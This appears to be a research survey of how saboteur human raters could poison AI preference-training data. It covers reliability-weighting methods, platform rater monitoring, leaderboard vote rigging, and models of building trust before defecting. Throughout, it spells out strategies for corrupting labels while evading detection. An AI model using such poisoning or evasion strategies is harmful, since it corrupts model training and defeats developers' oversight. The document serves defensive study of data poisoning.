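
### Weighting people and pairs

Huang and colleagues stay closer to Dawid and Skene. Their method, RGPO, takes pairs that several people have judged and estimates how often each rater says A, B or "tie" when the true preference is A, B or a tie. It uses these estimates to choose a label for each pair and drops the pairs it classifies as ties. On MultiPref, RGPO classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote.

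RGPO then weights each remaining pair for training by adding up the reliability scores of the raters on each side. A pair gets more weight when reliable raters agree. Under the paper's formula, at its default setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly divided one gets 0.5. If a trusted saboteur overruled two colleagues, the disagreement would lower the pair's weight, but the false label would still count for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

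The gains were uneven. On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with SimPO, another method, the win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the DPO version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on ordinary disagreement and planted no saboteurs. In MultiPref, which identifies raters, the lowest scores went mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify raters, so they treated each position in the list of labels as one rater, which gave them six. Win rates mostly improved there too, but a position may combine several people's work, so those six scores can't show whether RGPO would identify an unreliable individual.

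### Penalties for disagreement

All these methods describe a bad rater with error rates or a trust value, but a clever saboteur may behave in ways that such numbers can't describe. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman addressed this problem in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014) and extended the work in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017). They assume that most workers are honest and make random mistakes at some fixed rate, while adversaries can do anything, including colluding and studying everyone else's labels.

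Their simpler score, the soft penalty, uses only tasks on which workers disagree. On each of these tasks, a worker's penalty is 1 divided by the number of people who gave the same label, and the score is the worker's average penalty. If four people choose A and one chooses B, the four get 0.25 each and the fifth gets 1. In the table of five raters, this gives 0.31 for Raters 1 and 2, 0.43 for Raters 3 and 4, and 0.53 for Rater 5. The developer can then remove the people with the highest penalties before combining the labels.

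Jagabathula and colleagues proved that when adversaries always give the same label, honest workers can expect lower penalties than the adversaries only if the share of honest workers times their average accuracy is more than one half. If 70% of workers are honest, their average accuracy has to exceed 71%. Meeting this condition is not always enough, because an adversary who always says A is hard to distinguish from an honest worker when A is usually right.

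Colluding adversaries can beat the soft penalty by concentrating on the same tasks. Suppose three honest workers and four adversaries judge each task, and the adversaries all give the wrong answer. Each honest worker gets a penalty of 0.33 and each adversary gets 0.25, so the filter removes the honest workers. This can happen even if honest workers greatly outnumber adversaries across the platform, as long as the adversaries outnumber them on each task.

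The hard penalty is meant for such attacks. For each disputed task, it picks one worker from each side and gives each a full penalty, choosing them to spread the penalties as evenly as possible over the workforce. It adds up the penalties instead of averaging them, so someone who has many disputes can't dilute the total by labelling a lot. To settle a task, the algorithm compares the two workers it picked and takes the label of the one with the lower total.

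Jagabathula and colleagues proved a limit on how many tasks adversaries can corrupt, whatever their strategy. The proof assumes that honest workers make no mistakes and that every task is judged by at least one of them. Each task is credited to one of the honest workers who judged it, with the tasks spread as evenly as possible. Then k adversaries can corrupt no more tasks than are credited to the 2k honest workers with the most. If 100 honest workers could share 1,000 tasks evenly, with 10 each, two adversaries could corrupt at most 40. The limit is higher if some honest workers make mistakes.

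They also proved that some damage is unavoidable. In the simplest case, one adversary gives the opposite answer to one honest worker on every task. No algorithm can use the labels alone to identify the honest worker more reliably than a coin flip. More adversaries can imitate more honest workers in the same way, but collecting more honest labels for each task makes the attack harder.

Using the penalties to remove up to 10 workers from each of five real datasets improved the accuracy of six ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average. But in the 2014 paper's simulations, removing the 15 most penalised workers increased Dawid–Skene's errors by 49% when the adversaries were always wrong and had labelled many tasks. Dawid–Skene had been reversing the adversaries' answers, and the filter discarded that information. The simulations covered workers who answered at random, always answered wrongly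 or always gave the same answer.

### Attackers who make themselves look reliable

Miao and colleagues designed a more careful attacker. The attacker controls a few accounts, sees the honest workers' labels and knows that the developer will use Dawid–Skene. A program then searches for answers that change as many verdicts as possible while keeping the accounts' estimated accuracy high. It alternates between running Dawid–Skene on the current answers and adjusting them to improve the result. The resulting accounts agree with honest workers except where the verdict is easy to change.

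Miao and colleagues tried this on three real datasets: 2,134 photographs of smiles that workers had judged genuine or not, 8,315 pairs of product descriptions, and 1,000 tweets about companies. On the smiles, two malicious accounts with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the verdicts. When 27% of the workers were malicious, they changed nearly half. Accounts that always disagreed with the honest verdict had very little effect, because Dawid–Skene gave them low accuracies. The disguised accounts scored high compared with the honest workers.

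The tweets were much harder to corrupt, and the attack never changed more than about 2% of them. Each tweet had 20 honest labels on average, compared with about eight for each smile, so redundancy probably helped. But it can't be the only factor, because the product pairs had three labels each and were still harder to corrupt than the smiles. Honest workers may have agreed more often about products.

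Seeing everyone's labels is a big advantage that a rater on a private project would rarely have. But the accounts also kept their high scores when the attacker could see the honest labels for only 30% of the smiles. A saboteur who can tell obvious choices from close calls may not need to see any labels.

Miao and colleagues say that the methods of Jagabathula and colleagues would fail to detect their attackers, who often agree with the majority, but they didn't test this. Even if they are right, the limit on damage would still hold, because it doesn't depend on identifying anyone. However, the limit allows a lot of damage when there are many attackers. For the smile photographs, 27% means at least 17 attackers against 64 honest workers, and the limit would allow them to corrupt more than half of the photographs even if the honest workers were perfectly accurate.

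### One accuracy for the whole record

The attackers in Miao and colleagues' paper mix honest and false labels, while a patient saboteur gives the honest ones first. Dawid–Skene estimates one set of error rates from a rater's whole record, so the order of the labels doesn't affect the rater's weight.

Suppose two raters each get 900 labels out of 1,000 right. The first rater's mistakes are spread throughout, while the second gets the first 900 right and then lies 100 times in a row. Scored against an answer key, both have an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 2.20. That weight is about right for the first rater throughout. For the second, it is too low for the first 900 labels and far too high for the last 100, when every vote is wrong but still multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by nine.

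A longer record makes this worse. If the saboteur had given 9,900 correct labels before the 100 lies, their accuracy would be 99% and their weight 4.60. Months of honest work would raise the score and keep later lies from lowering it much. And if the developer calculates weights before each new batch arrives, the first batch of lies is weighted using a perfect record.

RGPO has the same limitation because it uses one fixed set of error rates per rater. Hosseini and colleagues use a single trust value for each rater and list this among the weaknesses of their method. RE-PO does update reliability, using a running average that gives more weight to labels used recently in training, but its data don't record when a rater gave each label.

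The 2017 paper by Jagabathula and colleagues assumes a steady error rate only for honest workers, and it mentions adversaries who label accurately at first and randomly later. Its limit on damage under the hard penalty applies to that strategy and any other. However, the limit covers only the number of corrupted tasks, and a saboteur with a particular subject in mind may need to corrupt only a few. The limit also requires several labels for each task and a right answer to recover. For subjective questions, the paper defines the right answer as the majority's opinion.

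A single accuracy figure also hides differences between subjects. A rater who always lies on a subject that makes up 2% of the work, and is 95% accurate on the rest, has an overall accuracy of 93% and a weight of 2.60. The method gives the rater's answers that same high weight on the subject where they are always wrong.

Estimating accuracy separately for each period and subject would expose some of these differences, and scores that discount old work would fall faster after a defection. But estimates from smaller samples are less certain. If a developer divides 500 labels among ten weeks and five subjects, each combination has ten labels. A rater who gets nine of the ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 98%, which corresponds to a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 3.9.

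## What laboratories and platforms do with rater scores

The companies that have described their raters in detail have mostly used track records and entry tests to decide who can rate, rather than how much each person's ratings count. This limits the influence a rater can gain from a high score, although strict selection also means each rater who passes supplies a larger share of the data.

### Approval rates on crowdsourcing platforms

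The best-known trust score in crowdwork is the approval rate on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that Amazon opened in 2005. The customer who posts a task approves or rejects each piece of work, and a worker's approval rate is the percentage approved. Customers can restrict a task to workers above some threshold, often 95%, and can also require a minimum number of completed tasks.

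Early evidence was encouraging. Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014), in *Reputation as a Sufficient Condition for Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, found that workers with approval rates above 95% rarely failed attention checks and gave better data than workers with low rates. The most productive of these workers gave the best data. The researchers concluded that customers who hired only high-reputation workers could do without attention checks.

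Eight years later, however, Peer and a different group of colleagues found that approval rates did not predict data quality. For *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (2022), they tested about 4,000 people from five suppliers of survey participants. Mechanical Turk's data were poor even with an approval filter, while data from Prolific, a rival platform, were good with or without one. One of the researchers had co-founded Prolific, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of suppliers, but less so about the finding on approval rates, since Prolific offers a similar filter.

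Approval rates may have been a weak guide because customers seldom reject anything. Rejecting work takes time and starts arguments, and Mechanical Turk automatically approves a submission if the customer doesn't review it before a deadline. A 99% approval rate can mean that customers were happy with the work or that few checked it.

A long record also makes a worker's approval rate slower to fall. A worker with no rejections would need 53 to drop below 95% after 1,000 approvals, and 527 after 10,000.

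Workers also complained, because a customer could reject a task, keep the work, refuse to pay and damage the worker's approval rate, often with little explanation. Irani and Silberman described these complaints in *Turkopticon* (2013), named after the browser tool they built so that workers could rate customers. Prolific limits researchers' grounds for rejecting work. This is fairer to participants, but a high approval rate there may only show that someone avoided serious failures.

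### How three laboratories chose their early raters

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the screening in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive topics. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its researchers' own. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on each, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

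The screen's effect is unclear. The contractors who passed agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and used them only to evaluate the finished models. This group agreed with one another about 77% of the time. These figures give no sign that screening produced more consistent raters, though the comparison isn't a controlled test.

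After the screen, everyone's labels counted equally. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each set of answers, so there was no second opinion for a weighting method to use. If the 40 contractors had shared the work evenly, each would have supplied 2.5% of it. A contractor could rank up to nine answers at once, so one dishonest ranking could add as many as 36 false pairwise preferences to the data.

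*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic didn't filter crowdworkers by the quality of their labels when training its first assistant. Instead, it spot-checked their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The resulting models still improved a great deal, which suggests that training can tolerate a lot of ordinary disagreement. A saboteur's errors differ from ordinary disagreement because they all push the model in the same direction.

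Meta's screen for Llama 2 was the most demanding of the three. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe four tests:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and was meant to take 50 minutes.
- In the second, candidates answered 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them.
- The third had 31 questions about the quality of answers. Candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26.
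- For the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta's staff graded by hand.

These tests should remove many unskilled raters. They also favour people who share the developer's taste, or who can work out what it is. A saboteur who has read the instructions carefully could pass by giving the answers Meta wanted.

Meta gave some labels more influence than others based on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer, not on who the rater was. Raters marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or about the same, and Meta trained the reward model to separate the two rewards by a larger margin for stronger preferences. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a label for an answer already ahead by 1 pushed the gap wider with a strength of 0.27. With a margin of 1, which Meta tried for "significantly better", the strength rises to 0.50. A rater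 could therefore nearly double the effect of that label by exaggerating their preference, without any change in their trust score.

None of these three papers describes weighting a label by its rater's reliability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention raters, so it has no pass mark to compare with the 75% from 2022.

### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

Drawing on leaked instructions, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with the user. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

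The contractors pick a task from a dashboard before they see the prompt. This would make it harder for a saboteur to target conversations on a particular subject, unless the task list shows the subject.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having chatbots do their work. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

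Other contractors check for AI use by looking for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue, and they may not use automatic AI detectors, which OpenAI's contractors are told are unreliable. They also may not tell a colleague why they suspect AI, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

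This secrecy makes the check harder to cheat, but it also means that a fast, honest contractor who happens to write like a chatbot can't rebut a suspicion that nobody explains. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes experts from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI to complete a task.

A saboteur who does their own work would show none of these signs. They would still have to justify a bad rating in the critique, which gives a reviewer much more to question than a preference label alone would.

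Cox also spoke to someone who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotaging the work, either by choosing answers at random or by deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. One anonymous account can't show how common this is, and nothing in it suggests that the person first built up a good record. It does show that the motive exists among paid raters, and in this case it came from unease about the work rather than from a rival company or a foreign government.

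Platforms can also promote a dishonest worker with a good record to reviewer. In an article that the forum user Infrapink reposted, a worker called Bob (not his real name) says that he secretly used AI for his tasks on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. Outlier then promoted him to a role catching other workers who did the same, and he searched screenshots of their desktops for signs of chatbots. The evidence is thin because the account is anonymous and secondhand. If it is accurate, Outlier's checks failed to detect his cheating, and the platform then relied on him to judge other workers.

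### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Internal documents suggest that vendors' checks have sometimes failed to stop behaviour much cruder than patient sabotage. The magazine *Inc.* obtained records of "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that helped to train Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields, according to Futurism's summary of the findings. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models.

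Gibberish is about the easiest kind of bad work to spot, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Scale could have caught a careful saboteur. If anything, heavy spam would help a saboteur, because reviewers busy removing nonsense have less time to check plausible work, and a rater who writes coherent sentences looks excellent by comparison.

Google may since have moved its work elsewhere. After Meta bought a large stake in Scale in June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to cut ties too. Changing vendors is a problem for trust scores because a rater's history with one company doesn't necessarily transfer to the next.

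### The complaints about Outlier

The fullest recent account of how a vendor monitors its raters comes from five complaints that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed against Scale AI on 27 October 2026 with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, whose tasks include writing prompts and ranking answers.

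Noyb's complaints against Scale AI cover tracking, identity checks and access to data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers run while people work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies platform work, found that someone could use these records to reconstruct a video of the whole session. Some of the trackers belong to outside companies. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among those that allegedly received workers' data.

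Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. According to the complaints, these checks are repeated without explanation. Repeating them can show Scale whether the person who opened an account is still using it or has, for instance, sold it to someone else.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement reported in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It says it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. The regulators had not ruled when these reports appeared.

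Scale acknowledges some of the monitoring in its own policies. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines a notice from August 2026 about a separate screen-recording tool. On monitored projects, the tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Automated detections can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Workers activate the tool themselves and can refuse, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. In the notice, Scale also cites its legitimate interests, not consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring under EU law, although it emphasizes consent in public.

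These tools can show whether the right person is at the keyboard and whether they have a chatbot open, but not whether their preference is sincere. Scale normally deletes screen images after seven days and videos after 90, unless an exception such as an investigation applies. The short limits protect workers' privacy, but someone who discovers a defection months later may find most of the images gone.

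Outlier's payments may also discourage careful rating. Bot Mutiny reports that Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone working all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes per task. A score based on output would reward the fastest raters.

### Scores that workers can't see

Le Bonniec also disputes that freelancers choose their own hours: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." noyb has asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Task assignment matters for sabotage as well as for employment law. If a platform sends more work to people with good records, a rater with a high score supplies more labels and so has more influence, even when every label has equal weight.

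Workers have had trouble finding out what data the platform holds on them. According to the complaints, four people asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none received an answer. Without the data, a worker who loses tasks can't easily tell whether the cause was a low score, a mistaken detection or a week with little work.

If a platform published every rule, workers could correct unfair scores more easily, but cheats would learn exactly how much they could cheat without being penalised. A platform could reduce this conflict by telling people their score, the broad reason for any penalty and how to appeal, without revealing which questions are gold questions.

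### Community Notes: a published gate for raters

X, formerly Twitter, takes the opposite approach and publishes the code and data behind its Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes every user sees. Like AI laboratories, X has difficulty deciding which raters to trust when there are no known correct answers, although its ratings don't train a chatbot.

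Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the original name of the system. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm then looks for numbers that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the rater scores notes in general. The numbers f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the version that X first documented, X showed a note to everyone only if its i_n was at least about 0.40.

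Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.4 for every rater, and raters have a viewpoint of either 1 or −1. A partisan note has an i_n of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Its predicted rating is 1 from one camp (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) and 0 from the other. A neutral note with an i_n of 0.45 gets 0.85 from both. If 90% of raters belong to the first camp, the partisan note has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.85, but only the neutral note passes, because the threshold applies to i_n.

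X also scores its raters. A rater's helpfulness score is roughly the share of their ratings that matched the note's eventual status, counting only ratings made too early to have copied the result. The score drops further if the rater endorsed a note that others have reported as abusive. The algorithm first runs with everyone included, then removes raters who score below about two-thirds, along with people whose own notes do badly, and runs again. The score affects only whether a rater is included in the second run, so someone who scores 95% has no more influence there than someone who scores 70%.

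New members must also rate other people's notes in line with the final outcome before they can write their own. A patient saboteur could do this honestly, then submit many ratings that don't match the outcome without falling below the threshold. Someone with 200 matching ratings could add 100 that didn't match and still have a score of 0.667.

The main protection against misleading notes is the requirement that people with different viewpoints support a note, so one trusted rater can't push it through alone. But the algorithm infers those viewpoints from past ratings. A group could have some members rate like their opponents for months, then use them to make a misleading note appear to have support from both sides.

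Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a minority of bad raters, between 5% and 20%, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. That is a large group on a platform with many contributors, though far fewer people rate any single note.

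### Testing strangers' votes on Arena

Arena is a model-comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Most of its early voters had no account, so they had no long record to score. The site shows voters two answers without naming the models, and reveals the names after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test for abnormal voters. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least that unusual from an ordinary voter. It then combines a voter's p-values with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

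M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

where j is the number of votes. A high M means that the votes are collectively hard to explain as normal behaviour. Suppose someone always votes for a model that wins only 20% of the time against the opponents shown, so that each p-value is about 0.2. After ten votes, M is 32.2, below the cut-off of 37.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate. After twenty, it is 64.4, just above the cut-off of 63.7, and the test flags the voter.

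If the favoured model wins half the time, each p-value is about 0.5 and adds only 1.4 to M, while the cut-off rises by about 2 or more with each extra vote. The test would never flag this voter, even after thousands of votes for the same model. As with gold questions, a manipulator is least likely to be caught where honest opinion is evenly divided, and on a leaderboard those contests decide which model ranks first.

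Hiding the models' names should prevent this kind of favouritism, but attackers can often work out which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did so with more than 95% accuracy. Using an offline simulation of the site, they estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the leaderboard if the site had no defences such as bot protection.

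*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can promote a model by voting in contests that don't include it. At the time, the site had more than 190 models, and any particular one appeared in only about 1% of new contests. Chatbot Arena calculates all the ratings together, so if model A has often beaten model B, extra votes for B make A's wins count for more and raise A's rating too. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes chosen in this way were enough to improve a model's rank.

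Both attacks were simulations, and the second estimate doesn't include the cost of getting past a live site's security. Arena's developers worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on the response. The site already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. The developers began adding a login and more checks that voters are human.

A login makes mass voting harder because the attacker needs many accounts instead of one browser. It also gives each voter a history, which Arena could use to catch people whose votes look odd over months. But an attacker who knew this could vote honestly during those months.

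## When building trust before defecting pays

Honest work takes up a saboteur's time and improves the model they want to harm. The project may also end before they have done any damage. Building trust first therefore makes sense only if the later harm outweighs these drawbacks. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in simple models with one or two advisers. In those models, whether a saboteur gains by building trust first depends on several conditions, some of which a developer controls.

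### The enemy who acts like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who has to decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. Because promises prove nothing, the other person can become credible only by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. A friend would do this anyway, but an enemy also has a reason to do it. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarizes Sobel's argument that behaving like a friend gives the enemy more opportunities later. The partnership lasts until one of them exploits it for their own gain.

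The theory also explains why long-term partnerships can survive without binding contracts. Even an enemy does good work as long as their reputation is worth more to them than what they would gain by betrayal.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives a version in which you can calculate what a reputation is worth. A decision maker wants to know whether the answer to some question is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely. An adviser has a clue that is right with probability γ. A good adviser reports the clue honestly, while a bad one wants the decision maker to believe the answer is 1. The adviser's reputation, λ, is the probability that they are good. In the last round of the game, a bad adviser always says 1, so on hearing "1" the decision maker should believe it with probability

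(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

Suppose the clue is right 90% of the time. If the adviser's reputation is 50%, hearing "1" raises the decision maker's belief from 50% to 63%. If the reputation is 95%, the belief rises from 50% to 86%. The same lie from a bad adviser therefore shifts the decision maker's belief almost three times as far at the higher reputation.

The bad adviser always lies in the last round because they no longer have a reputation to protect. In earlier rounds they may tell the truth to improve their reputation. Many rating projects, such as the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, have a known end date. A rater who doesn't expect to be rehired also has no reputation to protect in the final week.

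A dishonest adviser can sometimes profit from deception more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as financial gurus. When a guru's forecast turns out wrong, investors can't tell whether it was a lie or an honest mistake, so the guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Sabotage in preference labels is at least as hard to detect, because honest raters often disagree.

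In Morris's model, bad advisers say "1" more often than good ones, so saying it damages an adviser's reputation even when it proves correct. An honest adviser who wants people to listen in future may therefore say "0" against their own evidence, and if they care enough about the future, their advice carries no information. A rater whose income depends on a trust score might similarly reject the better of two answers because choosing it would look partisan. Making the score more valuable to keep saboteurs behaving well also gives honest raters more reason to hide what they think.

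### Waiting for higher stakes

A reputation is most useful to a saboteur if some occasions matter much more than others. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this timing problem in espionage and war. A government that has cracked an enemy's code or turned a spy can use the advantage now, at the risk of revealing it, or save it for something more important. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes pass a threshold.

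Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game. The paper's expected winnings match these rules: you roll a die each round, then either pay that many dollars to keep playing or collect twice that many and stop. Stopping at the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a 3 or higher wins $8.25, the best possible average. Waiting for a 6 loses $3, because you spend an average of $15 before collecting the $12 prize. Some patience therefore increases your expected winnings, but waiting for the highest roll is worse than not waiting at all.

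If every roll gave the same number, waiting would only cost money. Axelrod concludes that negotiators can sometimes divide treaties, such as those on arms control or troop withdrawal, into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side ever has a good moment to cheat. A developer could similarly spread sensitive comparisons over many weeks and many raters instead of collecting them in one batch that only trusted raters see.

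This is harder with raters than with treaties, because the developer may not know what the stakes are. Axelrod points out that the stakes depend on how relevant the secret advantage is to the event. A secret advantage in tanks, for example, is of little use in an air battle. To a saboteur who wants to promote a company, ten comparisons that mention it may matter more than 10,000 that don't, and the developer can't know this in advance.

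Axelrod also assumes that the person with the secret can't affect the stakes. On a rating platform, a rater often can, since a good record may bring more work, better-paid projects or a promotion to reviewer. Each week of honest work can then raise the next week's stakes, which makes waiting more attractive than in the dice game.

### Starting small

If sudden jumps in trust reward people who wait for them, the obvious response is to raise trust slowly. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes, and either can betray the other at any time. They start with small stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however suspicious they are at first.

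Raising a rater's influence slowly could push a saboteur to act early. Suppose a saboteur can strike only once, and each week there is a 5% chance that the project ends or their account closes first. Waiting a week is worthwhile only if the damage they could do grows by more than 5.3% (1/0.95 − 1) in that time. If the developer raises a rater's influence by 4% a week, the saboteur does best to strike at once, when their influence is smallest. But if the developer keeps new raters at a tenth of full influence for five weeks and then gives them all of it, waiting those five weeks multiplies the expected damage by 7.7 (10 × 0.95⁵).

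The slow schedule also has problems. At 4% a week, a good rater would need 59 weeks to reach ten times their starting influence, which is much longer than most contracts. A more secure or more determined saboteur, who faces only a 1% risk each week, would be willing to wait. The approach also relies on noticing the betrayal. Watson's partners separate because cheating reveals what a partner is, but a rater who slants a few close calls may reveal nothing.

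### Multiplicative weights

The economic models treat trust as a belief about someone's motives. Computer scientists have studied a more mechanical kind of trust, in which a formula adjusts each adviser's influence after every prediction. They call the advisers "experts", whatever their ability. The best-known formula, multiplicative weights, starts every expert with the same weight. After each round, once the right answer is known, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed factor ε between 0 and 1. Each expert's influence in the next round is their share of the total weight.

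If ε is 1/2, each error halves an expert's weight. An expert with three more errors than another has an eighth of the other's weight, whether after 10 rounds or 10,000. Because these multiplicative weights depend on the number of errors, a more accurate expert's relative weight keeps growing, whereas the log-odds weights used with Dawid–Skene depend on accuracy and stabilize once it does.

Suppose this rule weights an honest expert and a saboteur over 65 rounds. The honest expert is wrong every fifth round, while the saboteur always knows the right answer. The loss in each round is the share of the weight behind the wrong answer, from 0 if both experts are right to 1 if both are wrong. The table shows the total loss for several of the saboteur's possible plans, first with all rounds counting equally and then with the last 15 counting ten times as much.

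| What the saboteur does | All rounds equal | Last 15 rounds count tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No saboteur, honest expert alone | 13 | 40 |
| Lies in all 65 rounds | 14.3 | 41 |
| Copies the honest expert for 50 rounds, then lies | 14.3 | 53 |
| Tells the truth for 50 rounds, then lies | 14.3 | 132 |

A saboteur who lies from the start quickly loses influence. In 13 of the 65 rounds the honest expert is wrong too, which adds 13 to the total loss. In each of the other 52 rounds, the loss equals the saboteur's share of the weight, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. These shares add up to only about 1.3.

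The saboteur who tells the truth for 50 rounds helps the system greatly at first. The honest expert makes ten errors in that time, but the saboteur increasingly outweighs the expert, so the system's loss is 1.3 instead of 10. By round 51 the saboteur has 1,024 times the honest expert's weight. The 15 lies then add a loss of 13.1, compared with 3 if the honest expert had worked alone. Overall, the saboteur reduces the loss by 8.7 and then adds an extra 10.1, a net harm of about 1.4, which is hardly more than the constant liar's.

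If the last 15 rounds count for more than the others, the patient saboteur helps while the stakes are low and does harm once they rise. If those rounds count ten times as much, the patient plan does about 92 units of harm beyond the honest expert's own errors, while constant lying still does about 1.3. If they counted less than about 87% as much as the others, the developer would have gained from employing the saboteur.

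The 1,024-to-1 lead depends on the saboteur being much better at the job than the honest expert. A saboteur who only copied the honest expert for 50 rounds would start lying with the same weight as the expert, which is why the third plan in the table does less damage (53 rather than 132). Against a saboteur who is that much better, though, adding a few honest experts would barely help. If there were nine honest experts with ten errors each, the saboteur would still have 99% of the weight.

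A longer honest period also lets the saboteur do harm for longer. After 500 truthful rounds, the saboteur would have made 100 fewer errors than the honest expert, and would need to tell 125 lies to lose its lead, because a lie reduces the lead only when the honest expert is right.

### What the theorems say about lying

The table assumes a few particular plans. Several papers study which plan would be best for a malicious expert to follow against multiplicative weights when every round counts equally.

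Whether a saboteur benefits from building trust first depends partly on how errors are measured. *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice* (Truong and Kiyavash, 2013) proved that lying at every step is best under logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. One big early lie does so much damage that the saboteur gains nothing by building trust first. In the paper's experiments, lying at every step was also best under squared loss. For absolute loss, the measure used in the table, the experiments suggested that the saboteur should switch between lying and telling the truth at some threshold.

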